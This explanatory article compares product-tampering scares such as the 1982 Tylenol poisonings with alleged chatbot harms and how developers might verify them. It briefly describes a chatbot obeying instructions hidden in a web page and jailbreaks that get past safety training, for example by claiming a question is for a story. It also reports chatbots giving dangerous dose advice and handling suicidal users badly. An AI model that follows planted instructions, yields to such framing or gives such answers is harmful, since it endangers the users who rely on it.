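# What product tampering scares teach about responding to alleged AI harms

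## What do product tampering scares and alleged AI harms have in common?

In both product tampering scares and alleged AI harms, a company has to respond before it knows whether the claim is true. A customer might tell a soft-drink company that a can held a syringe, or a user might post a screenshot in which a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a common painkiller. Doing nothing may leave other people in danger, but apologising or pulling the product may make a fabricated story more believable.

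Makers of food and medicine have dealt with alleged harms from their products for longer than AI developers have. Product tampering in the United States goes back to the 1890s, when someone put cyanide in containers of Bromo-Seltzer, according to the encyclopedia article *Product Tampering*. Few Americans had heard of tampering before 1982, when seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. Congress passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act a year later, and regulators began to require tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines. Publicity about tampering also prompts complaints from worried consumers, most of which prove unfounded.

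Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now face a similar stream of reports. Users and their families allege that a chatbot gave dangerous advice or took an action nobody asked for. Some of these claims are true, but a developer usually cannot tell which from the claim alone.

### The terms

Tampering is deliberate interference with a product after its maker has finished it, or outside the maker's control. EBSCO's *Product tampering* lists motives such as spreading panic, extorting money and killing a particular person for the life insurance. Contamination is a broader term for the real presence of something harmful in a product, whether by accident or by tampering. Sudan 1, an illegal dye, turned up in more than 160 British food products in 2005 because of a manufacturing error, so the foods were contaminated but nobody had tampered with them.

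American law defines tampering more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With A Consumer Product* explains to prosecutors that Congress did not mean the Act to cover someone who poisons a product at home after buying it, although a federal appeals court read the wording more broadly in 1993. For a company investigating a bottle, where it was interfered with matters less than the fact that somebody else did it.

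A hoax is a report whose author knows it to be false. This definition closely follows U.S. criminal law. *Tampering with consumer products*, a section of the U.S. Code, provides up to five years in prison for spreading a claim of dangerous tainting that the speaker "knows is false." (The statute covers food, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and household goods that people use up, so a forged chatbot screenshot would probably fall outside it.) A mistaken report is sincere but wrong about what happened or why.

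A hoax differs from a mistaken report only in that the reporter knows it is false, and a company cannot tell which it has on the first day. To deal with this, investigators at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food and medicines, explain the law to people who report tampering, without accusing anyone. According to the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2026* (2026), many people do not know that a false report is a crime, and some may withdraw their statements once they learn it.

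A copycat is a hoax or a real act of tampering prompted by publicity about an earlier case. Copycats killed people in the decade after the Tylenol deaths, so the word does not imply a fake.

An alleged AI harm is a claim, not yet established, that an AI system produced a harmful output or took a harmful action. Whether such a claim counts as an "AI incident" depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions that public databases and regulators use. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts only events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. A forged screenshot might qualify for the database on the day it appears but could never meet the OECD's test. Totals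 based on the two definitions therefore measure different things.

### Four kinds of allegation

Once investigators have finished, an allegation usually turns out to be one of these:

- A defect of the maker's own. Workers rinse the factory equipment badly and cleaning fluid gets into the bottle, an example from the FDA's *ORA Lab Manual Vol. IV Section 14* (2022). A chatbot, asked a plain question about a painkiller, gives ten times the safe dose.
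- Interference by an outsider. A blackmailer puts rat poison in a jar of HiPP baby food, as police in Austria suspected in the case behind AGES's *Rat poison in HiPP baby food* (2026), a warning from the country's food safety agency. Someone hides instructions in a web page, and a chatbot that reads the page for a user follows them.
- An honest mistake. A shopper takes crystals in tinned salmon for broken glass; they are struvite, a harmless mineral that can form during canning, as Antrim and Newtownabbey Borough Council's *Food complaints* tells residents in Northern Ireland. A user blames one company's chatbot for an answer that came from another company's app.
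- A fabrication. A customer drops a syringe into an open can and says it was there all along. A user rewrites a chatbot's answer on the screen and then takes the screenshot.

Sorting the reports is harder than the list suggests, because each one contains two claims: that the harmful thing is there, and that it got there in a certain way. The syringe in the hoaxer's can is real, but the hoaxer lies about how it got there. Similarly, a user can tell a chatbot to repeat word for word a sentence that could get someone killed, crop the instruction out of the screenshot and post the rest. The developer's records would confirm that the model produced those words, but the post would still mislead readers about why it did. A developer will get this case wrong if it checks only whether the words are genuine, or if it finds the misleading crop and assumes the words are forged too.

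The FDA warns that investigators sometimes suspect tampering because only a few units are bad, then trace the problem to the factory. Manufacturing faults and sabotage are hard to tell apart before laboratory work, so the agency's analysts approach both in much the same way. With chatbots too, the rarity of a harmful answer is weak evidence that the software is not at fault, because of how it generates answers.

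What counts as a defect rather than outside interference can also change. Before 1982, a bottle that anyone could open and reclose unnoticed was normal, but the packaging rules that followed made it defective. Developers face a similar dispute over jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak that takes an expert several days seems comparable to breaking a seal, but if a teenager can do it by saying the question is for a story, the product looks more like a bottle without a seal, and the developer has a defect to fix.

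### Two errors and who pays for them

A missed failure means dismissing a true report or realizing too late that it was true. A false alarm means acting on a report that someone fabricated or got wrong.

A missed failure first harms the next customers, who buy another bottle from the same shelf or ask the same chatbot a similar question. The company suffers later, through lawsuits and lost trust, if at all. A false alarm costs the company money immediately, through lost sales and the cost of withdrawal, which means taking a product, model version or feature wholly or partly out of use. It also hurts shopkeepers, staff and people who relied on the product. For example, if a developer responds to one forged screenshot by making its chatbot refuse all questions about drug doses, a parent who asks how much medicine to give a feverish child gets no answer.

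Even when contamination is real, public fear can hurt producers whose goods are safe. According to *Product Tampering*, after a Palestinian group said in 1978 that it had injected mercury into Israeli citrus fruit, about a dozen people suffered mercury poisoning and Israeli orange exports fell by 40%. Investigators thought someone had tampered with the fruit in the shops, but growers whose fruit was sound still lost sales.

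A company has a reason to doubt bad news because a false alarm hurts it immediately, while a missed failure mostly harms strangers. Publicity can have the opposite effect, because once a story leads the news, a dramatic withdrawal may look responsible whether or not the report was sound.

For a given quality of evidence, a company that demands more proof before it acts will have fewer false alarms but more missed failures. Better evidence reduces both errors, and a simple precaution can limit the damage while the evidence comes in. In June 1993, after two people in Washington state reported syringes in cans of Diet Pepsi, the *Food and Drug Administration Statement on Diet Pepsi Tampering* (1993) advised drinkers in four states and Guam to pour the drink into a glass first. This took little effort and would have protected them if the reports had been true, although a public warning also creates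 publicity, which encourages copycats.

Companies that receive more reports than they can investigate also need triage, which means deciding which reports to handle first and how much effort to give each. One guide is the base rate, the share of similar past reports that proved true. The base rate is a poor guide on its own because even if only one report in a hundred is true, that report may involve cyanide.

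### How chatbots produce and record answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. The model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

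Engineers can reduce this randomness. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Even then, answers vary on ordinary commercial servers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this to batching: a server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips do their arithmetic. That slightly changes the rounding, which can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With special software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 answers matched. Such software can reduce a server's output by about a third, so companies have a good reason not to use it by default.

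Because one model version serves millions of people, even very rare answers matter. Suppose people ask a certain kind of question ten million times a day, and the model gives a dangerous reply once in a million times. It would give about ten dangerous replies a day, but an investigator who repeated the question 1,000 times would have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. A developer could therefore truthfully report finding nothing in a thousand tries while users were still getting dangerous replies.

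The model version may also have changed in the meantime. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name or announcing the update. OpenAI gives programmers who use its models a "fingerprint" code with each answer, which helps them notice such changes, but a member of the public with a screenshot has no such code.

The model receives more than what the user types. The developer, or another business building on the model, usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. Many chatbots also keep notes from a person's past conversations and feed them into later ones, and the model receives everything said earlier in the same conversation. Two people can therefore type the same sentence and get different advice for reasons neither can see.

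The developer often holds a log of what a user sent and what the model returned. The user may have a transcript, which is a copy of the conversation as a screenshot, pasted text or a shared link. If the log survives, comparing the two can settle whether the words are genuine. Sometimes there is no log, because the developer deleted it under its privacy rules or because the conversation took place on a model that somebody downloaded and ran on their own computer. Sidhu and colleagues add that storing user data raises privacy problems, and that even records with the names removed can sometimes be traced back to a person.

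A developer that holds the logs may still miss the trouble in them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Complaints from outside are still one of the main ways a company learns that something has gone wrong.

### Where the comparison may fail

A tampering complaint normally comes with a physical object to examine. A can has a lot code and a seal, and a laboratory can sometimes tell how long a poison has been inside from how it has broken down. FDA investigators collect at least six intact units of the same product, from the same lot if possible, for analysts to compare with the suspect one. A screenshot of an AI's answer can be forged, and a careful forgery may leave no trace. Running the prompt again is a poor substitute for testing intact units because the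 answers vary so much. Unlike cyanide, which harms anyone who swallows it, a wrong dose on a screen hurts somebody only if a person follows the advice, so an investigator also has to find out what the reader did next.

Control of the evidence also differs. The customer has the can, and a government laboratory can test it without the manufacturer's consent. With a chatbot, the best record is usually on the accused company's servers. The developer may therefore be able to check in minutes what would take a laboratory days, but outsiders often have to take the company's word for the result, and the company may have no right to publish a private conversation to prove its point.

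A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers can change it for every user within hours, whereas a drinks company that recalls a product has to get the cans back from shops and kitchens, and some never return. This makes it easier for the developer to act early, but a clumsy fix reaches everyone just as quickly, and the developer may lose the chance to reproduce the fault unless it keeps a copy of the old version. None of this applies to models that developers release for anyone to download. The developer can't recall or change those copies, so it is in a worse position than the drinks company, which can recover at least some of its cans.

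## How often did tampering reports turn out to be true?

*Pepsi Case Was Quick to Tamper With Public Mind*, a June 1993 Los Angeles Times story, printed the FDA's figures on tampering complaints for three years. The agency verified roughly a tenth to a fifth of the complaints it received in those years.

| Year | Complaints | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 874 | 137 | about 16% |
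| 1986 | 1,714 | 166 | about 10% |
| 1992 | 230 | 48 | about 21% |

In all three years, most complaints were not verified. The verified share was lowest in 1986, but that year had the most verified cases. Complaints had risen by 840 since 1983, and verified cases had risen by 29, or a fifth. A company that relaxed in 1986 because so few complaints were verified would have misjudged the danger. By 1992 the share had doubled, although verified cases had fallen by more than two thirds. The share depends heavily on the number of unfounded complaints, so it is a poor measure of how much tampering is going on.

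Other published percentages are calculated differently. Jack Rosette, a packaging consultant writing in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1992), estimated that Americans reported about 1,800 possible cases a year. He set aside about 1,300 of them as manufacturing defects, false claims or false alarms, and wrote that investigators confirmed about 11% of the other 500. That amounts to about 55 cases a year, or 3% of all reports, compared with the FDA's 10% for 1986. Rosette also wrote that fewer than 5% of the 1986 reports involved anything potentially harmful. If so, about half or more of the tampering that the FDA verified that year could not have hurt anyone.

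### Why "verified" is a lower bound

Investigators can verify tampering only when the evidence survives. Customers throw packages away, and a careful tamperer may leave no marks. In February 1986, after a woman in Peekskill, New York, died from cyanide in a Tylenol capsule, FBI agents said they had no evidence of tampering but cautioned that this did not rule it out. Later that week the bureau concluded that somebody had probably tampered with the capsules after they left the factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Discounts Tampering at Tylenol Plant*. The agents had a body and a bottle with cyanide in it, which is far more evidence than they would have had from a customer with a stomach ache and an empty packet.

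Some real cases never become complaints. Also in 1986, according to *Product Tampering*, a doctor in Washington state certified emphysema as the cause of a man's death, when his wife had poisoned him with cyanide in Excedrin, another painkiller. In *Product Tampering Crime*, a review for forensic scientists, Logan (1993) stresses how much detection depends on someone requesting the right toxicology tests.

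An "unverified" complaint could still point to a real fault. Betsy Adams, an FDA spokeswoman, told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of complaints came to nothing or turned out to be a manufacturing problem, such as one that damages a seal. A manufacturer would want to hear about a damaged seal even if nobody had tampered with the product. The share of complaints that pointed to a real fault was therefore higher than the table suggests, but we can't tell from these figures how much higher.

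### Waves of reports

Rosette counts only 37 tampering complaints to the FDA from the early 1970s up to 1982. In the month after the Tylenol deaths that year, the agency counted 270 suspected incidents and had so far judged 36 of them, about 13%, to be real, according to Time's *Copycats Are on the Prowl*. So the FDA found about as many real tamperings in that one month as it had received complaints in the previous decade. In one of the real cases, a man in Colorado needed emergency surgery after somebody put mercuric chloride, a poison, in his Excedrin. In another, eye drops containing hydrochloric acid burned a man's corneas.

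Later accounts sometimes leave out the 36. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* says the FDA tallied more than 270 "different incidents of product tampering", presenting every suspected case as actual tampering.

Monthly reports rose and fell with news coverage. According to *Product Tampering*, they rose from 20 to 200 in a month in early 1984, then fell to 10 a month once the press lost interest. They reached 326 in February 1986, after the Peekskill death, and a record 456 the next month, after heavy coverage of glass in baby food. If these figures come from the same records as the yearly total, those two months accounted for about 46% of all complaints in 1986. The monthly figures are probably best treated as approximate, because the encyclopedia also dates the FDA's first tampering statistics to 1984, a year after the first total in the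 table.

#### Girl Scout cookies, 1984 and 1986

The jump in 1984 began in March, when somebody in St. Louis reported staples and needles in a box of cookies sold by the Girl Scouts, an American youth organization. About three weeks later, United Press International's *Copy cat* (1984) reported that more than 150 tampering cases were under investigation in 24 states. The FDA eventually examined nearly 500 reports about the cookies and found no proof of tampering, Adams said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pepsi Reels From Reports Of Product Tampering*.

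The two totals are compatible, since one is a running count from the third week and the other covers the whole scare. The encyclopedia's peak of 200 a month is harder to reconcile with a total of 500, unless the wave lasted longer than the encyclopedia implies or many people complained to the police and not to the FDA. The FDA's figure seems the best of the three because the agency examined the reports itself.

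That November, The Pantagraph (1984) printed the fullest account of what investigators found, from a Girl Scout official in Illinois. The official said the FBI and others had found no tampering in the bakeries, thought a nationwide conspiracy unlikely, and attributed many of the cases to hoaxes by children. Many of the reported pins and pieces of glass were actually shafts of wheat or crystallized sugar. Nobody was seriously injured and the police arrested no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Girl Scout Cookie Sales Feature Resistant Boxes*. Some councils called off their sales. The 15 councils in northern Illinois and Indiana faced losses of about $750,000, but donors covered most of that.

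The scare may still have prompted some real tampering with other products. United Press International reported that a teenager bought a Hostess snack cake with something sharp in it, and that police then found foreign objects in five more Hostess products at the same shop. Nobody had bought those products yet, so a customer's hoax at home would not easily explain the objects in them.

In March 1986, people in Indiana reported finding needles, pins, glass and aluminum in Girl Scout cookies. The state board of health confirmed seven of the first 16 reports, according to Stars and Stripes (1986), although officials who remembered 1984 had good reason to expect none. "Confirmed" meant that inspectors had found foreign objects in the cookies. A pin that a child had pushed in at home would count, so the seven cases establish contamination but not who caused it. The FDA's yearly counts of "verified"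 cases are also a less certain lower bound, because they could include staged cases if the agency used this looser test. The *Los Angeles Times* did not explain which test the FDA had used.

#### Australian strawberries, 2018

In September 2018 shoppers in Queensland found needles in strawberries, and reports soon came in from the rest of Australia. Authorities had received more than 200 reports by the end of the month, according to *Recommendations made in strawberry tampering report*, a Food Safety News article on the official review. They linked the credible cases to three brands and believed that only a few of the incidents were related to the original one. The Canberra Times' *Poor regulation contributed to strawberry contamination crisis report says* gives a police total of more than 230 reports across 68 brands. That total probably includes reports made after September.

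Authorities attributed most of the later incidents to hoaxes or copycats. That category includes both false reports and real needles, so we can't use it to calculate what share of reports were true. The review also criticized police media units in two states for naming additional brands, which complicated the response and hurt the industry.

The needles in the first punnets were real, but no court has found anyone responsible for them. SBS's *'Vindicated': Charges dropped against woman accused of strawberry needle contamination* (2021) reported that police had charged a former strawberry farm supervisor, but prosecutors dropped every charge in July 2021, just as the trial was due to start. After two days of argument over evidence, the prosecutors decided that they "no longer had a reasonable prospect of securing a conviction", according to a statement reproduced in Sydney Criminal Lawyers'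 *What Does the DPP Consider When Deciding Whether to Withdraw Criminal Charges?*

### Where the extra reports come from

Logan describes how one documented case of tampering led to many false alarms, copycats, threats and falsified reports. These came from several groups of people, who react to publicity for different reasons.

Some real offenders take the idea from the news. After the Tylenol deaths, a few people saw that they could disguise the murder of a relative as the work of a random poisoner. Snopes, a fact-checking site, describes an insurance salesman who tried to kill his wife with a cyanide capsule in a packet of Sudafed, a cold remedy, and put five more poisoned packets in shops to divert suspicion. His wife survived, but two strangers died. David Lance, the security manager at the food company Heinz, described another case in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1988), in which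 a man tampered with Contac, also a cold remedy, hoping to profit when the maker's share price fell.

Rosette warned police against automatically labeling similar complaints as copycats, because someone who hears of a hoax may repeat it with real poison.

Other people make false claims for money or attention. Lance wrote that the food manufacturers' association investigated about 5,000 consumer claims a year for its members and kept a list of "repeaters." Extortionists who threaten to poison a product rarely do it, and Lance quotes a trade saying that "callers don't kill and killers don't call." Lance worked for a company that paid for such claims and may have been quick to see fraud. The saying is about threats, and a company would be wrong to apply it to complaints from customers who had already opened the product.

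Other reports come from honest customers who have started checking products more closely. The new packaging rules gave them a seal to inspect, and Rosette links this new awareness to the rise in complaints. Time described consumers who blamed any nausea or headache on poison. Customers who look closely find harmless oddities, such as the sugar crystals in the cookies, but they also find old faults they used to miss. Complaints about real defects can therefore rise after a scare even if the factory has changed nothing.

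#### Real symptoms without a poison

Some people who complain are ill, and their symptoms can spread without any poison. In June 1999 pupils at a Belgian secondary school felt sick after drinking Coca-Cola, and within days pupils at other schools had similar symptoms. Belgians were already anxious about food because they had learned a few weeks earlier that dioxin, a toxic chemical, had got into animal feed.

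Gallay and colleagues (2002), in *Belgian Coca-Cola-related Outbreak*, ran a case-control study at five of the schools, comparing pupils who had symptoms such as headache, nausea and dizziness with pupils who had been at school the same day and stayed well. About 13% of pupils fell ill at the first school, against fewer than 4% at the other four. The researchers thought it reasonable to attribute the first school's early cases to the drink, and concluded that mass sociogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group by anxiety and example, could explain most of the other cases.

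The company had found sulfur compounds in the gas it used for some of its bottles, enough to make the drink smell bad but apparently too little to poison anyone. So the first pupils were probably right that something was wrong with their drinks. An investigator could have dismissed the whole outbreak as nerves after testing only cans from the later schools, or blamed the drink for every case after testing only the first bottles.

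### Poisoned Halloween candy

Every October, American parents hear warnings about strangers who give children poisoned or booby-trapped Halloween candy. For *The Razor Blade in the Apple* (1985), the sociologist Joel Best and Gerald Horiuchi searched newspapers published from 1958 to 1984 and found 76 reported incidents. They found no case in which a stranger's treat had killed or seriously injured a child, and most of the reports they could follow up looked like hoaxes.

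Two children's deaths had seemed to fit the story. In Detroit in 1970, a boy died of heroin that was first said to be in his candy, but he had found a relative's supply. In Texas in 1974, a father poisoned his own son's candy with cyanide for the insurance money. The reports were right that the children had been poisoned but wrong about who was responsible.

The fear peaked in 1982, when more than 40 communities banned trick-or-treating, according to Time. People did find pins in candy bars that month, but Snopes found no case in the wave after Tylenol of somebody poisoning candy and handing it to children at the door. Best's method could miss minor injuries because it relies on newspapers, which might never hear of them. The lack of past cases also didn't rule out future ones. In 2000, prosecutors charged a man in Minneapolis with putting needles into candy bars and giving them out, and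 one needle pricked a child, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Often Does Halloween Candy Tampering Really Happen?*.

The Halloween record also makes it hard to use a single rate for "tampering", because averaging reports of adulterated painkillers with reports of poisoned treats would have been misleading about both. In October 1982, some of the painkiller reports involved people who had nearly died, but there were no known victims of strangers poisoning Halloween treats.

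### What counts of AI incidents can show

Public counts of AI incidents come mainly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. They identify four problems with raw counts like these:

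- Incidents are complicated and analysts have no standard way of classifying them, so two people can count different things.
- A rising count may mean that AI systems have become more harmful, or only that more people use them.
- Readers may take missing data as a sign that no harm occurred.
- The totals depend on what people choose to report, and dramatic events in English-speaking countries have the best chance of getting in.

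The researchers tested their method on reports of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for the United States in 2024 and 77 in 2025, an apparent increase of nearly tenfold. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the trend, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The counts were inflated partly because the monitor's software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a report of a lawsuit months after a death can enter the monitor as a new incident.

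The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but one entry can cover thousands of people. The researchers estimated that its matching entries represented two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the 2025 total. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

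Most such conversations never reach a database. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which people sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 (60%) and 4 million in 2025 (a third), so the chatbots improved while the number of bad responses grew. The FDA's figures for 1986 are similar in that verified cases rose while the verified share fell, although that was a share of complaints rather than conversations.

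These estimates are rough. They assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. The researchers also concluded that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, but the probability of this was only 59% in their own model. Even if the estimates are a hundred times too high, chatbots handled about 40,000 such conversations badly in 2025, and the two databases described fewer than ten individual cases from that year. So a developer cannot treat a short list of published incidents as evidence that its model is safe.

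The researchers recommend comparing trends instead of totals, which corrects for reporting bias only if the bias stays constant. It did not stay constant in 1984, when news coverage caused tampering reports to rise tenfold within a month. A widely reported lawsuit over a chatbot could plausibly have the same effect on AI incident counts.

There is no figure comparable to the FDA's for the share of AI reports that have been verified. Neither of the two databases counts how many allegations investigators checked and how many held up. The AI Incident Database lists 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions, but that ratio, about 25%, doesn't measure the share of reports that were true, because most submissions are news articles and several can describe the same event.

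New reporting laws are unlikely to show soon what share of allegations against chatbots are true. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities do not have to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and catastrophic kinds of harm, and it does not require public disclosure either. For now, anyone who claims that most allegations are false, or that most are true, is guessing. A developer could calculate the share of true complaints among those it receives, but it would also have to publish how many it could not resolve, or readers would assume those were false.

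## How was real poisoning caught, and how was it missed?

Counts of verified reports don't show how the reports were verified. In three well-documented cases of real poisoning, someone knew or suspected the key fact before the people who could warn the public did. The gap was less than a day for Tylenol in 1982, about twelve days for Excedrin in 1986, and twenty days for HiPP baby food in 2026.

### Tylenol, 1982

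On September 29, 1982, a healthy young man named Adam Janus collapsed at his home near Chicago and died in hospital at 3:15 that afternoon. The doctor, Thomas Kim, told the family the cause was probably a heart attack or a stroke, though a pathologist would have to investigate. Janus's brother Stanley and Stanley's wife Theresa went back to the house and collapsed there too. The fire lieutenant at the scene told his crew that these were not heart attacks, according to Criminal's *The Tylenol Murders* (2022), a podcast episode in which two Chicago Tribune reporters recount the case.

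Chuck Kramer, a fire lieutenant, phoned Helen Jensen, a nurse and the town's only public health official. She questioned Adam's widow and searched the house, checking the coffee, the home-jarred fruit and the prescription medicines. In the bathroom she found a 50-capsule bottle of Extra-Strength Tylenol and a receipt showing that the family had bought it that day. Six capsules were missing, and three people had fallen ill. "I said, 'It's got to be the Tylenol,'" she recalled in WTTW's *Who Committed the Tylenol Murders?*. She took the bottle to the hospital and showed it to somebody from the county medical examiner's office, who was skeptical, and eventually she went home.

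A skeptic could reasonably have objected that people take painkillers because they already feel ill, so an open bottle in a sick household proves little.

A phone call that night answered the objection. Another firefighter, Phil Cappitelli, rang Kramer to ask what had happened, and Kramer mentioned Tylenol. Cappitelli's mother-in-law worked with a woman in another suburb whose 12-year-old daughter, Mary Kellerman, had died that morning after taking it. Kramer called the paramedic who had gone to Mary's home, heard that her symptoms matched, and told the hospital that something was wrong with the Tylenol. Kim knew of only one chemical that could kill so fast. He sent two vials of blood by taxi to a 24-hour laboratory, which found cyanide that night. Of the 44 capsules in the Janus bottle, four contained cyanide, at almost three times the lethal amount.

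Adam Janus's death had a plausible innocent explanation until two more people in the same house collapsed. Kellerman's was a single death in another town, and it was linked to the Janus case only because two firefighters knew each other.

#### What the batch numbers showed

The Janus and Kellerman bottles came from the same batch, made in Pennsylvania by McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that produced Tylenol. Investigators would expect a shared batch if something had gone wrong at the factory.

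On October 1 the company learned that another victim's capsules came from its plant in Round Rock, Texas. Moore (1982), in *The fight to save Tylenol*, a feature for Fortune magazine, explains that this made factory poisoning less likely, since a poisoner would have had to get into two plants in different states. McNeil's executives already had other reasons to doubt it. The mixing machines would have diluted a small dose of cyanide until it was nearly harmless, and the bad capsules would have turned up all over the country. Samples from the first batch had also tested normal. David Collins, McNeil's chairman, took the call about Round Rock at about three in the morning and missed its significance. He recalled thinking only that "now I've got two lots to recall instead of one."

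The poisoned capsules came from two plants, which makes a factory accident very unlikely. But both batches could still have passed through one warehouse, so Moore goes slightly too far in writing that the second plant proved somebody had poisoned the capsules in Chicago. Investigators needed separate evidence to rule out a shared warehouse, and critics later focused on this point.

#### The order of the warnings

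The most detailed account of the response is a 2022 Chicago Tribune investigation that Windy City Word reposted. Together with a short history on The Caucus Blog (2019), it gives this sequence:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, morning | Cook County medical examiner's office | Told the public that Tylenol capsules were killing people |
| September 30 | Arlington Heights police | Took Tylenol off the shelves in their town |
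| September 30, afternoon | Johnson & Johnson | Recalled the first batch, more than 93,000 bottles |
| October 1 or soon after | Johnson & Johnson | Recalled another 171,000 bottles from a second batch |
| October 2 | Jane Byrne, mayor of Chicago | Banned the sale of all Tylenol in the city |
| October 5 | Johnson & Johnson | Recalled all Tylenol capsules nationwide, about 31 million bottles |

Edmund Donoghue, a deputy medical examiner who was in charge only because his boss was out of town, issued the first warning. He phoned McNeil beforehand, and its executives asked whether he had to name Tylenol and whether doing so was a little premature. He asked them for a better alternative, and when they couldn't think of one, he named Tylenol in the warning.

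Naming the product also helped find other victims. In neighboring DuPage County, the deputy coroner had two unexplained deaths of young mothers, Mary Reiner and Mary McFarland. Criminal reports that he began to wonder about a connection when he heard the broadcasts. A vaguer warning about "a painkiller" might not have prompted that.

All seven victims seem to have taken their capsules on September 29, so the warning came too late for them. Even if the medical examiner's office had acted on Jensen's suspicion at once, it could have saved only those who took capsules late that evening, possibly including Paula Prince. Prince, a flight attendant, bought her bottle that night, and her friend and sister found her body two days later. The warning probably saved other people. Three more poisoned bottles surfaced after the deaths. A woman had bought one of them on September 29 from Frank's Finer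 Foods, the grocer that sold Reiner her bottle, and she later handed it in to the police.

Local officials gave conflicting advice about what to do with the capsules. A police announcement on the radio told people to destroy them, while Ty Fahner, the Illinois attorney general, said to throw them away or keep them in a plastic bag. Destroying the capsules removed the danger but also the evidence, so although testing eventually identified eight poisoned bottles, nobody knows how many others people flushed or threw out.

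#### The national recall

Business schools still teach the October 5 recall as a model of corporate ethics. The recalled bottles had a retail value of more than $100 million, and the company estimated the cost of the recall at $100 million before taxes. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 37% to about 7%.

Accounts differ on who wanted the recall. Moore reports that James Burke, Johnson & Johnson's chairman, was already arguing for it on October 4, when he met officials in Washington. The FBI feared a recall would make the poisoner feel victorious, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The next day, after an apparent copycat in California put strychnine in Tylenol capsules, the FDA agreed to the recall. The Tribune reports that the FDA was pushing for a national recall while the company was still withdrawing single batches. Fahner told the newspaper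 that he had asked Burke early on to pull everything, and that Burke took a few days to agree.

Moore wrote within two months of the events but relied on Burke, who had a reason to describe himself as the one pressing for action. The Tribune had police records and many more witnesses, but the witnesses were recalling conversations from 40 years earlier. Both accounts put several days between the first public warning and the full recall, and local officials had acted more drastically in the meantime.

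The recall outside the Chicago area probably removed little or none of the Chicago killer's poison. All the poisoned bottles that the Tribune traces to a shop came from that area, where officials had already told people to stop taking the capsules. Nobody could have known this on October 5, and the California case suggested that the danger was spreading. The recall also brought in capsules for testing, and two of the eight poisoned bottles were among those people had returned.

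Byrne's ban shows how a withdrawal can be too broad. It covered every Tylenol product, including a prescription painkiller with codeine that hospitals relied on. The company supported removing Extra-Strength capsules from shops but argued that a total ban would cause problems for patients, and Byrne rejected the objection.

Less than two months after the deaths, Tylenol capsules returned in a box with glued flaps, a plastic band around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle. By the fall of 1983 the brand had recovered to 30% of the market.

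#### Cyanide at the plant

Johnson & Johnson had to correct itself about whether it kept cyanide at its plant. When Collins arrived at the Pennsylvania plant on September 30, he first asked McNeil's executives whether they used any there, and they said no. Later that day he learned that McNeil used it to test raw materials in a quality-control building next to the production lines. The company told the press the following morning.

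Moore calls this a reversal that briefly embarrassed the company. That implies reporters had heard the earlier denial, though he does not quote it. In his account, the executives were misinformed and corrected the mistake within a day. He credits the company's openness with repairing its credibility.

At the time of the correction, nobody at the company seems to have addressed how easily people could get at the poison. On October 5 the county's chief toxicologist visited the plant, becoming the first member of the investigating task force to see either factory. He concluded that the bottles could not have been contaminated during manufacturing, but he also found potassium cyanide in three unlocked laboratories, which the company said more than 1,000 people had access to. FDA tests then showed that the plant's cyanide had a different pattern of trace elements from the cyanide in the capsules.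 This was much better evidence in the company's favor than its own assurances.

The FDA had defended the factories before it had that evidence. On October 1 its spokesman, Bill Grigg, went on national television and dismissed the possibility of tampering at the plants. He told the Tribune that he knew more investigation was needed, but that Americans were panicking. His conclusion has held up so far, although he announced it four days before anyone from the task force visited a plant.

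#### Later criticism of the response

Some critics think the poisoner contaminated the capsules earlier in the supply chain. Scott Bartz's book *The Tylenol Mafia* (2012), on which Reiner's daughter Michelle Rosen collaborated, criticizes the authorities for quickly ruling out the warehouses and repackaging firms that handled the capsules. If the authorities were wrong, the poison may have entered while the company or its distributors still controlled the product.

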